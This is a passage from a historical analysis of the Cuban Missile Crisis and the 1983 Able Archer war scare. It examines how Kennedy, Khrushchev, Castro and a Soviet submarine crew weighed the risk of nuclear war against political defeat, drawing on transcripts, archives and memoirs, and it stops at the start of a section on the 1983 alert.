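On 19 October Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They had already agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning but were divided about an invasion. The transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (ed. Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) shows that Kennedy began with the likely Soviet response. If he attacked Cuba, he said, the Soviets would probably seize West Berlin, the Western-held half of a city deep inside communist East Germany. That would leave him only one option, "to fire nuclear weapons", which he called "a hell of an alternative". If he did nothing, he expected Khrushchev to wait until the missiles were ready and then put pressure on Berlin anyway.

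Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, disagreed with almost all of this. He expected no Soviet reprisal if the United States made plain that it would fight for Berlin. He thought the blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their missiles and would "lead right into war". "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," he added, referring to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Everyone at the table knew that Kennedy's father had supported that agreement. When LeMay later told the president he was in "a pretty bad fix", Kennedy answered, "You're in there with me."

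Kennedy and the Chiefs disagreed mainly about probabilities. LeMay thought a strike was less likely than a blockade to end in disaster, and Earle Wheeler, the army chief, called the full sequence of air strike, blockade and invasion the "lowest-risk course of action" for protecting Americans. Given those estimates, even someone with no interest in beating the Soviets would have chosen to attack, so the transcript doesn't show that the Chiefs minded a nuclear war less than Kennedy did. They probably meant what they had told him, because they kept complaining about half-measures after he left, unaware they were being recorded. They may still have believed a strike was safe partly because they wanted one.

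Kennedy acknowledged that the missiles in Cuba added little to the military threat. David Shoup, the commandant of the Marines, pointed out that the Soviet Union could already hit the United States from its own territory. Kennedy agreed that the missiles "add to the danger" but did not create it. He said the Soviets had, or soon would have, enough weapons to kill 80 or 100 million people, and at that point "you're talking about the destruction of a country". He thought the main argument for acting was political. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American strength everywhere depended on others believing the United States would respond, and that doing nothing in Cuba would weaken that belief in Berlin. Kennedy agreed and said "that's why we've got to respond".

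On October 20, Taylor told his colleagues that the president might want to hit the missiles as early as the next day, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20* (1993). (These notes were handwritten in 1976 and typed in 1993, and they summarize what was already a summary.) That afternoon Kennedy chose the blockade and kept the air strike in reserve. He enforced the blockade gently. The National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that the navy let the tanker *Bucharest* through to Cuba because it carried only oil, which was not on the banned list.

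### The argument over Turkey

Kennedy and most of his advisers disagreed over Khrushchev's public demand on 27 October that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy thought that "any other rational man" would see this as "a very fair trade". His government had tried to remove the Jupiters the year before because they had little military use. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, reported that the Turks regarded the idea as "absolutely anathema". Bundy warned that the allies would think the United States was selling out their security for its own, and that the alliance would decline sharply as a result.

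Kennedy replied that the allies had not understood the alternative. If he refused the trade and then bombed Cuba, the Soviets might take Berlin or strike Turkey, and the same allies would say he should have accepted. He reminded the group "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow". While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara described how the fighting might spread. He said an attack on Cuba would almost certainly lead to an invasion. The Soviets would then probably strike the Jupiters, and NATO would have to hit back at Soviet ships or bases in the Black Sea. McNamara called that "damned dangerous" and wanted to disarm the Jupiters before any attack, to give the Soviets less reason to strike Turkey.

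Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, persuaded Kennedy to start by answering Khrushchev's first letter. Thompson thought this might be enough, because Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy doubted it and said several times that Khrushchev would raise the missiles in Turkey again. He agreed to send the reply anyway, but insisted that work on the missile sites in Cuba had to stop.

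### After the U-2

The transcript shows that when news of the U-2's loss arrived, McNamara proposed destroying the site that had fired on it at dawn the next day, and Kennedy at first seemed to go along with him. Kennedy suggested that they announce the loss and then, without further warning, "just take the reprisal". His response has nonetheless become a famous example of restraint, and Sherwin writes that he had "the good sense and will" to reject the Chiefs' demands to bomb the site.

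By the evening he had changed his mind. He wanted to "keep tomorrow clean", send low-flying planes over Cuba again, and wait for an answer from Moscow. If the Cubans or Soviets fired again and no satisfactory answer came, the United States would attack all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday. The National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) confirms this plan and records that Kennedy called up 24 reserve air squadrons, with 14,000 personnel, which an invasion would need. The Chiefs had asked that afternoon for the main air strike by Monday at the latest, with an invasion to follow. Kennedy had therefore postponed a decision by about a day, an important delay at that point, but had not ruled out force.

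The danger was also greater than Kennedy knew. According to Sherwin, the CIA believed there were 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000, and it had missed 35 short-range nuclear weapons meant for use against a landing. A local commander had shot down the U-2 without orders from Moscow. Sherwin also describes a Soviet submarine captain who thought he was under attack and came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Because Kennedy didn't know these facts, they aren't evidence of how much risk he was willing to take.

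### What Robert Kennedy told the ambassador

At about 7.45 that evening Robert Kennedy met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. His main message was that war was imminent and that the Americans would make critical decisions within 12 to 24 hours, according to The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017). He also said the United States would remove the Jupiter missiles.

Sources differ on how firmly the United States committed to removing its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Bundy and Blight's notes describe the assurance as little more than information that the missiles would probably leave in due course. *Cuban Missile Crisis Trading the Jupiters in Turkey*, which Bernstein based on declassified minutes and parts of Robert Kennedy's papers, calls it a "hedged promise". A translator's note to the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) describes an explicit bargain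 in which the United States would remove the Jupiters once the Soviets had dismantled their sites in Cuba, as long as the Soviet leaders kept the offer secret and unwritten. A few days later Robert Kennedy refused to accept a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the offer, which suggests that both sides understood they had made a deal.

Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, is the least reliable of the well-known sources on this point. It came out in 1969, after his death, and concealed the trade. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, had completed the manuscript. The book also implies that news of the U-2 came before the president approved the reply to Khrushchev, but the transcript shows that it came later. Its best-known line about the meeting with Dobrynin, that the demand to remove the missiles was not "an ultimatum but a statement of fact", may well be accurate,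 but the book suggests that the threat alone worked. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy speaks against discussing Turkey with the allies and wants to stay "hard and tough". According to an account on History News Network, he opposed the trade throughout and delivered the offer out of loyalty to his brother.

The secrecy also shows that Kennedy was willing to give up the missiles but not to be seen doing so. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) recounts that in December 1962 two journalists close to the president published an article in which an unnamed official said that "Adlai wanted a Munich" because Stevenson had favoured trading bases. Kennedy had made much the same trade six weeks earlier. His insistence on secrecy created an extra risk on the night of 27 October, since Khrushchev might have needed a public concession. Kennedy accepted that risk to protect his standing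 at home and in the alliance.

### Rusk's fallback plan

Kennedy may also have been ready to make the trade openly. In 1987 Dean Rusk, who had been his secretary of state, disclosed that the president had prepared a way to do so. Andrew Cordier, a former UN official, would ask U Thant, the acting secretary-general, to propose that both sides withdraw their missiles. Kennedy could then accept a request from the United Nations instead of giving in to a Soviet demand. He never used the plan, because Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles before it was needed.

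If Rusk's story is true, Kennedy was prepared to concede more than any of his critics knew. Rusk is the only source, and he told the story a quarter of a century later. He said that only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known about the plan, and the other two were dead by then. His account does fit the tapes, on which Kennedy returns to the trade all day, and Rusk didn't exaggerate the plan. In the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says* (1987), he called it one of several options, along with tightening the blockade to buy time, and said Kennedy would not necessarily have used it at once.

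### "Between one in three and even"

Sorensen reported in his 1965 biography of Kennedy that the president put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "between one in three and even". People have since used the figure loosely. For example, the Harvard Gazette (2007), reporting on an event with Sorensen, attributed the same odds to historians judging "in hindsight" and included an estimate of 100 million deaths.

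If Kennedy believed these odds when he chose the blockade, they are the most direct evidence we have of his threshold risk, the highest chance of catastrophe he would accept to avoid this defeat. But he gave them after the crisis, describing how it had seemed to him at the time, and we have them from a loyal aide. He states no such number in the transcript of 19 October or in Bundy and Blight's transcript of 27 October. A leader who has survived a crisis may also remember it as more dangerous than it felt. If the odds describe the last weekend, after the U-2 was lost, they aren't evidence of what he was willing to risk a week earlier.

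The odds also referred to war, which might not have meant catastrophe. A war could have begun with air strikes on Cuba or fighting around Berlin and stopped there. Kennedy feared it would escalate, and in his speech of 22 October he said that after a worldwide nuclear war "even the fruits of victory would be ashes in our mouth". But as far as we know, he never said how likely a smaller war was to become a general one.

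The decision rule shows how much these questions matter. Standing firm makes sense only if e, the leader's enmity, is greater than (p − r) / (1 − q − r). Here p is the chance of catastrophe after standing firm, r is the chance of catastrophe after conceding, and q is the chance of losing anyway after standing firm. The table applies the rule to Sorensen's odds. All the other probabilities are invented for illustration.

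| How to read the odds | e must exceed, if war was a one-in-three chance | e must exceed, if war was an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any war is a catastrophe, and conceding is safe | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| As above, but standing firm also has a one-in-four chance of ending in defeat | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Only half of possible wars become catastrophes, and conceding is safe | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Only half become catastrophes, and conceding leaves a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe | 0.07 | 0.17 |

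The last row is probably closest to how Kennedy saw the choice on 19 October, because he expected a dangerous confrontation over Berlin even if he left the missiles alone. If so, he could have made the same choice without minding defeat very much. The first two rows would imply that he considered a political defeat at least a third as bad as nuclear war, which is startlingly high for a loss that left the country intact.

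Kennedy did not think the missiles themselves threatened the nation's survival. He was trying to avoid a lesser defeat, in which the Soviets kept a base he had publicly said he would not tolerate and his own position and the alliance were damaged. So even the higher figures would not be evidence of how much he would have risked to prevent a Soviet conquest. They might also overstate how much he cared about the base itself, since he saw it as connected to Berlin.

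Kennedy's offer on 27 October to remove the Jupiters gives a limit in the other direction. He still thought there was some chance that Khrushchev would back down without it, but he made the offer because it looked safer. His e for that particular loss was therefore below 1, and probably far below, since he had wanted to remove the missiles for more than a year.

### Was it worth the risk?

The harshest verdict on Kennedy came before the tapes and the secret trade were public. In *Cold War and Counterrevolution* (1972), Walton charges that Kennedy "consciously risked nuclear catastrophe" without a good enough reason. He points out that the United States had put missiles next to the Soviet Union and called them defensive, so it could hardly treat Soviet missiles in Cuba as an outrage. He also blames American policy for the crisis, because the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs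 in 1961 and the trade embargo that followed had given Cuba good reason to fear another attack.

Walton thinks domestic politics pushed Kennedy towards the brink of war. Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans had spent weeks accusing him of weakness over Cuba. On 4 September he had responded by warning publicly that if offensive missiles appeared there, "the gravest issues would arise". Once they appeared, he could not ignore them without humiliation. Sherwin quotes a letter Kennedy wrote soon after the Bay of Pigs, in which he doubted that his presidency could survive "another catastrophe like this".

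The recordings support a good part of this case. Kennedy said that the country could live with the missiles and that the important effects were political. The recordings offer less support for the claim that he was thinking mainly about the election. On 19 October he talked far more about Berlin and the allies than about voters, though he knew he was being taped and had reasons not to discuss votes.

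Kennedy's defenders can now reply that Walton didn't know how far Kennedy was willing to go to avoid war. Kennedy argued for the trade against most of his advisers, offered it secretly, and, if Rusk is right, had a public version ready. This also affects the decision rule, because a leader who intends to concede before the shooting starts accepts a smaller p than one who intends to hold out to the end. The blockade may therefore have looked much less reckless to Kennedy than it did to outsiders.

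That reply is only partly convincing. Stevenson had suggested negotiating over bases before the blockade began, but Kennedy waited until the last weekend, when nuclear forces were already on alert and people had started to die. Only three Americans knew about the fallback plan, so it couldn't have reassured Khrushchev if he were deciding whether to strike first, or restrained a submarine captain or an anti-aircraft crew. Kennedy's willingness to back down made a deliberate war less likely but left the risk of an accidental one largely unchanged.

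### Would he have attacked?

Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Blight, after editing the transcript, was confident that Kennedy might have tightened the blockade or traded the missiles but "would not go to war". Good evidence supports that view. Kennedy told the group he would rather try a total blockade than military action if the Turks and NATO rejected a trade. He also said that if the record showed he could have removed the missiles through a deal over Turkey, "I don't see how we'll have a very good war."

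Other evidence suggests that Kennedy would have attacked. By the evening of 27 October, he and his closest advisers saw only two ways to get the missiles out, a strike on the following Tuesday or the trade, according to the National Security Archive's *Tommy Thompson, Kremlinologist* (2018). The preparations for an invasion were real, and Kennedy spoke several times as if he might have to order one. After studying the newly released documents closely, Bernstein concluded that they could not settle whether he would have attacked.

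Blight's confidence also depends on what counts as going to war. Kennedy could have chosen not to invade Cuba and still carried out his conditional plan to bomb the anti-aircraft sites on Monday. His advisers believed that Soviet crews manned those sites, so the raid would probably have killed Russians. He had told the Chiefs on 19 October that Moscow would have to respond to such deaths.

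## Why did Khrushchev withdraw while Castro urged a nuclear strike?

Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba because he thought an American attack was close and saw nothing to gain from the war that would follow. Fidel Castro, who expected the same attack, urged him to destroy the United States if its troops invaded to occupy the island. Khrushchev stood to lose a base, while Castro stood to lose his government, his country's independence and probably his life. Their positions also conflict less than they seem to, because Castro was writing about what to do after an invasion and Khrushchev was trying to prevent one.

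### The Presidium from 22 to 28 October

The best record of Khrushchev's deliberations is a set of terse notes that Vladimir Malin, a party official, took at meetings of the Presidium, the party's top decision-making body. Malin often left out who was speaking and seldom recorded anyone's reasons.

The first meeting began at ten in the evening on 22 October, Moscow time, four hours before Kennedy announced the blockade. The Soviet leaders knew only that he would say something important about Cuba. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), Khrushchev said that "we do not want to unleash a war" and that he had wanted to "intimidate and restrain" the United States. He thought it tragic that the Americans could attack, the Soviets would respond, and a large-scale war could follow.

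He then considered two responses. The Cubans could claim the weapons as their own and threaten to use them, or Soviet forces could use their short-range tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield and hold back the strategic missiles that could reach American cities. He proposed that the Soviet commander in Cuba put his troops on alert but not use nuclear weapons at first. If the Americans landed from the air, the troops could use the tactical weapons, but they would need an order from Moscow to use the strategic ones. The Soviet Union would then have been the first to use nuclear weapons, even though he had just said that the fighting could spread.

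Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, advised waiting until one in the morning, because acting sooner might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. Then the text of Kennedy's speech arrived, announcing a blockade, not an invasion, and the Presidium adjourned. The next morning it recalled the ships that were still far from Cuba, including those carrying the longer-range missiles. But it sent four submarines onward and told a freighter with 68 nuclear warheads to head for the nearest Cuban port.

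By 25 October Khrushchev wanted a settlement. *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962) records him proposing to dismantle the missile sites if the Americans gave a commitment "not to touch Cuba". His colleagues called this a "correct and reasonable tactic". Two days later, in *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he said that the Americans would probably not bring themselves to attack, though nobody could guarantee it. "I think that we should not be obstinate," he said. He then added a demand, saying that if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, "we will end up victorious." The public letter demanding the removal of the Turkish missiles came out of this meeting.

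On 28 October Khrushchev no longer thought he had time to bargain. Castro had warned him that an attack was coming within days. In *Khrushchev Remembers*, the memoirs he dictated after losing power in 1964, Khrushchev recalled that Soviet intelligence also thought an invasion was probably unavoidable without a quick agreement. Malin's notes for that day, in *Presidium Protocol 63*, begin with Khrushchev saying that "we have issued an order to inflict a retaliatory strike" if the Americans attacked, and then that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations". The notes mention Robert Kennedy's private assurance about Turkey only after Khrushchev had dictated his acceptance. If Malin kept to the order of discussion, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw before the Presidium took up that offer.

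His demands therefore rose when he thought an attack unlikely and fell when he thought it close. A leader who considered losing the missiles worse than nuclear war would have had no reason to give way as the danger grew, so his e for that loss was below 1. How far below depends on estimates he never wrote down. Suppose he thought withdrawing was safe, while holding out carried a 20% chance of nuclear war and a 40% chance of losing the missiles anyway. Conceding was then better if his e was below 0.33. If he instead put the chance of nuclear war at 5%, his e must have been below about 0.08.

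The order to retaliate is harder to interpret. Malin doesn't say which weapons it covered or where they would land, and according to the archive's summary, he noted no proposal for a pre-emptive strike or for any strike outside the Caribbean. Because the order was secret, Khrushchev can't have meant it to frighten Washington. He also wrote to Castro that day that they would have to fight an invasion "with everything". He seems to have been willing to run a greater risk for Cuba itself, and for the more than 40,000 Soviet troops there, than for the missiles. But he never had to decide whether to carry out the order, and he might have cancelled it once an attack began.

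### "Who won?"

Two days after the settlement, Khrushchev explained himself to Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak party leader. He said that Castro had proposed starting an atomic war and that the Soviet leaders were "completely aghast", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). "What would we gain if we ourselves started a war?" he asked.

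Khrushchev's answer to Castro was largely practical. He argued that a first strike could no longer knock the enemy out, because missiles underground and on submarines would survive to hit back. Millions would die, "in our country too", and Cuba would be the first to vanish. In Ellsberg's framework, where a leader compares waiting with striking first, Khrushchev valued a first strike so little that he would have ordered one only if he were almost certain of an American nuclear attack.

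Khrushchev also insisted that he had won. He said he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba, and the Americans had now promised not to attack it. The missiles had little other military value, because the Soviet Union could hit the United States from its own territory. "It was one concession for another," he said, and he was pleased that he now appeared to the world "as a lamb".

Khrushchev badly needed to claim victory, because China was accusing him of surrender and Castro was furious. In the same conversation, he misled Novotný about the Turkish missiles and cheerfully admitted that his foreign minister had lied to the Americans on the party's orders. His claim of victory may have been just an excuse. If he believed it, he would hardly have seen the withdrawal as a defeat, because he had given up a base but kept an ally.

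Khrushchev's remarks about the horror of nuclear war are more credible because they fit what he had just done and what he wrote to Castro the same day. In that letter, he asked Castro to compare an American attack and a thermonuclear war with his own concessions, and thought "the conclusion is clear".

### The quotation about national honour

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Moscow, Washington and the Vatican, spoke with Khrushchev several months after the crisis. Cousins (1977), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an anniversary editorial in the *Saturday Review*, recalled Khrushchev saying that he had asked his military advisers whether they could promise that holding fast would not kill 500 million people. They looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor, and seemed more afraid that the Chinese or the Albanians would accuse Moscow of weakness. Khrushchev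 asked what good it would have done him in his last hour to know that both countries lay in ruins but "the national honor of the Soviet Union was intact".

Cousins published this fifteen years after the crisis, and the earlier record doesn't confirm it. He visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and again the following April. After the first visit he reported to Dean Rusk, and the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* reproduces Rusk's notes. In them Khrushchev talks about farming, Stalin and other subjects, but not national honour. The published text omits several paragraphs on Vatican business, and Khrushchev could have made the remark in April, so its absence doesn't show that Cousins invented it.

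Cousins told the story differently in a television interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (1986). In this version, Khrushchev says he has nightmares about how close the war came and calls it "insanity" to risk destroying both countries out of pride. Cousins does not mention the 500 million deaths or the scornful advisers. He also says Khrushchev explained why he stopped "the blockade", although the blockade was American.

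In both versions, Khrushchev thought pride was a terrible reason to risk nuclear war, and he probably did say something like that. The scene with the advisers is more doubtful. Malin's notes show Khrushchev's colleagues supporting him on 25 and 27 October, and the defence minister had urged delay on the first night. The notes are too brief to rule out a quarrel, but Khrushchev was talking to an American with access to Kennedy and had reason to present himself as the only sensible man in the Kremlin.

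The 1977 quotation also describes more complete ruin than Khrushchev's other remarks do. He wrote to Castro on 30 October that in a nuclear war the Soviet bloc would have "suffered greatly", and in his memoirs he recalled telling Castro that "we would somehow have survived". He clearly regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, but he may not have thought it would be the end of his country.

### What Castro asked for

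In his letter of 26 October, Castro told Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely an air raid on particular targets, with a full invasion less likely but possible (full text in Castro and Khrushchev (1962), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*). His proposal applied only to an invasion "with the aim of occupying" Cuba. If that happened, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let the Americans get into a position to "carry out a nuclear first strike against it". He argued that the invasion "would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", in an act of self-defence, and that "however harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

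In his letter, Castro never directly tells Khrushchev to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet ambassador in Havana, Aleksandr Alekseev, was with Castro while he dictated it, from two until seven in the morning, and was puzzled by the phrasing. He asked whether Castro meant that the Soviet Union should strike first. Alekseev (1962) reported in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee* that Castro did not want to say so directly, but said that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should not wait for their first nuclear blow and should "erase them from the face of the earth". Castro put the chance that the attack would not come at only 5%.

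When the letters became public in late 1990, newspapers drew opposite conclusions from them. The Los Angeles Times published *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*, while Deseret News published *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990). Each headline is partly right. Castro wanted the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear attack after an invasion had begun and before the United States had used a nuclear weapon, which would have been both first use and pre-emption. He was not asking for an immediate strike, or for one in response to an air raid.

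Khrushchev wrote back on 28 October without mentioning the proposal. He announced the settlement, asked Castro for "patience, firmness and more firmness", and complained that Castro had shot down an American plane the day before. Castro replied that Cuba had mobilised fifty anti-aircraft batteries because a surprise attack could have destroyed the missile sites. He agreed to hold fire during the negotiations but refused to allow inspections on Cuban soil.

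In his letter of 30 October, Khrushchev told Castro that Castro had "proposed that we be the first to carry out a nuclear strike", but left out Castro's condition that Cuba be invaded first. He wrote that such a strike would have started a world war in which the Cuban people would have "perished heroically". He added, "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die".

Castro objected to this summary as soon as he read it. In *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Alekseev (1962) reports that Castro said on 31 October that he had not suggested striking first during the crisis. He had meant a strike if the Americans attacked Cuba and "Soviet people would be perishing together with the Cubans". Alekseev replied that Moscow had understood the condition, but should even then look for other means before using nuclear weapons. Castro suspected a bad translation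 until Alekseev showed him his own drafts beside the telegram. Castro also wrote Khrushchev a reply, which Alekseev described as composed "in a very emotional state". Alekseev suggested that Moscow either leave it unanswered or send a conciliatory letter praising Castro's frankness and courage.

Khrushchev's memoirs contain a similar scene from a later visit by Castro to the Soviet Union. Castro flatly denied having suggested a nuclear strike, his interpreter contradicted him, and they checked the documents. Khrushchev says Castro was embarrassed. He also wrongly describes the letter as a call to strike before the Americans could destroy the missiles in Cuba.

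### Did Castro prefer annihilation to defeat?

Castro's letter may mean that he considered an American conquest worse than nuclear war. Or he may have believed that an invasion would bring nuclear war whatever Moscow did, so a Soviet strike would not add to Cuba's losses.

The decision rule shows how Khrushchev and Castro differed. Castro had in mind a situation in which American troops were taking over the island. If Khrushchev held back at that point, the result would be defeat, unless nuclear war came anyway. Striking would almost certainly lead to nuclear war, with perhaps a small chance that enough of the communist world survived to count as the winner. The table uses invented probabilities to show how high e would have to be for striking to make sense to someone who shared Castro's aims.

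| Chance of nuclear war even if Moscow holds back | e must exceed, if striking offers no hope of victory | e must exceed, if striking offers a 2% chance of victory |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.60 |
| 100% | No limit can be inferred | No limit can be inferred |

So the letter shows a preference for catastrophe only if Castro thought Cuba might fall without a nuclear war and saw no hope in a nuclear strike. His promise that the danger would be gone "forever" suggests he had some hope. If he also thought nuclear war was nearly certain, even a very small hope would have justified his advice.

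Castro later said he had been certain that a US invasion would lead to nuclear war. "Nuclear war would have been the result," he told former American and Soviet officials at a conference in Havana in January 1992, and he said Cubans were resigned to the idea that "we would disappear". Blight and Lang (2018), who organised the conference, conclude that he was rational, given his belief that Cuba was doomed. By their account, the Soviet and Cuban forces on the island all assumed that the fighting would turn nuclear almost at once. According to dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, a blog post on the conference, Castro had also taken an earlier letter from Khrushchev as "a clear and firm determination to fight" and could not imagine a retreat.

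These recollections date from thirty years later, but Soviet documents show that the belief was reasonable. On 22 October the Presidium had discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. Khrushchev also told Novotný that an American attack on Cuba "would mean nuclear war".

The letter fits this explanation less well. Castro was warning Moscow about what the Americans might do after occupying Cuba, so he could imagine the island falling before a nuclear war began. The 5% he gave Alekseev was the chance of avoiding any attack at all, and he thought an air raid was more likely than an invasion. His recollections in 1992 were not entirely consistent either. The National Security Archive reports that he acknowledged at the same conference that an invasion would have killed hundreds of thousands of people, which is far short of the disappearance of 7.5 million.

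Blight and Lang also suggest a motive that points towards an e above 1. They think Castro wanted the United States destroyed so that Cuba's destruction would be a martyrdom instead of a meaningless slaughter. If he expected the Americans to annihilate Cuba and leave the Soviet Union in peace, then asking for a world war meant preferring a shared catastrophe to the worst possible defeat. But most of the martyrdom language is in commentary that Blight and Lang wrote in Castro's voice and placed between the paragraphs of his letter. Castro's stated reason for striking, in the letter itself, is to protect the Soviet Union and humanity from an American first strike.

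A slightly weaker version of the second reading is more likely. Castro seems to have thought that an occupation of Cuba would very probably lead to nuclear war, and that in such a war it was better to strike first. That view is compatible with an e above 1, but also with a much lower one. Khrushchev disagreed with him mainly about whether striking first would do any good.

Castro's conduct after the crisis is some evidence against the idea that he wished to die. He ordered the Cuban batteries to hold fire, and he told Alekseev on 31 October that he would accept Brazilian mediation if the Americans met his conditions, which included giving up their naval base at Guantánamo. He bitterly resented the settlement and remembered feeling indignant when others felt relieved. Herbert Marchant, the British ambassador, who thought humiliation better than being wiped out, compared Cuba to a country that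 enters a boxing match and finds it is "only the prize money". Castro put up with that humiliation, although Khrushchev had left him little choice.

In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked Castro whether his advice still seemed logical. In *Fidel Castro*, Goldberg reports that Castro replied, "knowing what I know now, it wasn't worth it all." By then Castro knew that the invasion had never come and that his government had outlived the Soviet Union. He may have changed his mind about the value of what he had been defending, or he may only have learned new facts.

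### The submarine B-59

On the night of 27 October, a few men on the Soviet submarine B-59 may have come close to making the choice for both governments. It was one of the four submarines the Presidium had sent onward, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. American ships had hunted B-59 for days and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo. The temperature in parts of the boat had reached 50°C, the air was foul and sailors were fainting.

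Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave the most dramatic account, published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

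Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced, according to a comparison of the accounts by the National Security Archive (2022). In his account, American planes flew low over the boat with searchlights and guns, and Savitsky thought the war had started. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

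Unlike Orlov and Ketov, Arkhipov was on the conning tower. When he finally described that night in public, in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (Arkhipov, 1997), he didn't mention a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He says that a plane's searchlights blinded the captain, who "physically could not give any orders". By the time the captain could see, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov describes the emergency dive only as something that could have happened, and says that nobody below would then have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them.

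He had reason to leave things out. He was angry at the newspaper that first published the story, which he thought was part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces, and Savitsky was dead. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention the incident either. Orlov and Ketov disagree about where it happened, but two other officers from B-59 also said that Savitsky called for the torpedo. Savitsky probably did give some such order, but it is much less certain how close the crew came to firing.

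In his reported words, Savitsky put the navy's honour above his own life, but they don't show that he preferred nuclear war to defeat. If he thought the war had already begun, he would not have believed he was starting it. Arkhipov says the crews had unreliable contact with Moscow and pieced together the news from American radio broadcasts. They only learned how close the two countries had come to war when they got home, where an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

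## What does the 1983 war scare show about Soviet and American leaders?

The 1983 war scare is poor evidence of how Soviet leaders ranked defeat against catastrophe, because nothing forced them to choose between the two. It is better evidence of what they believed about American intentions, although historians disagree about what those beliefs were. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and some Soviet air units armed their aircraft and went on alert. Some historians think Soviet commanders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, while others think it worried hardly anyone important in Moscow.

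### The exercise and the search for warning signs

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised decisions and messages without moving armies. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of manoeuvres for which 170 radio-silent flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. In the 1983 script, as Miles summarises it in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Soviet forces invade West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replies with nuclear strikes on East European cities, then launches an all-out attack when the advance continues.

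The timing was bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace on 1 September, killing 269 people. NATO was also about to install Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet officials feared that these could reach Moscow. Herbert Meyer, a senior American intelligence official, estimated the flight time at about ten minutes in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2013).

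Several features of the 1983 exercise were new. A British report from March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), found that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with forces already at General Alert, but in 1983 messages sent beforehand moved them there on paper, in stages, from normal readiness. An eavesdropper could more easily have mistaken this for a real build-up. Some aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. However, President Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise because the National Security Council wanted to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

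The KGB and allied intelligence services were already looking for early signs of a surprise attack through Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of things to watch for. The services considered signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, blood-donation drives, the evacuation of museum collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Officials in Moscow could then mistake those reports for confirmation of their fears.

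### The alert and Perroots's decision

Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that the KGB thought Able Archer might be preparation for an attack. He knew nothing about the Soviet air force's actions that week, and the evidence for those actions comes from American signals intelligence.

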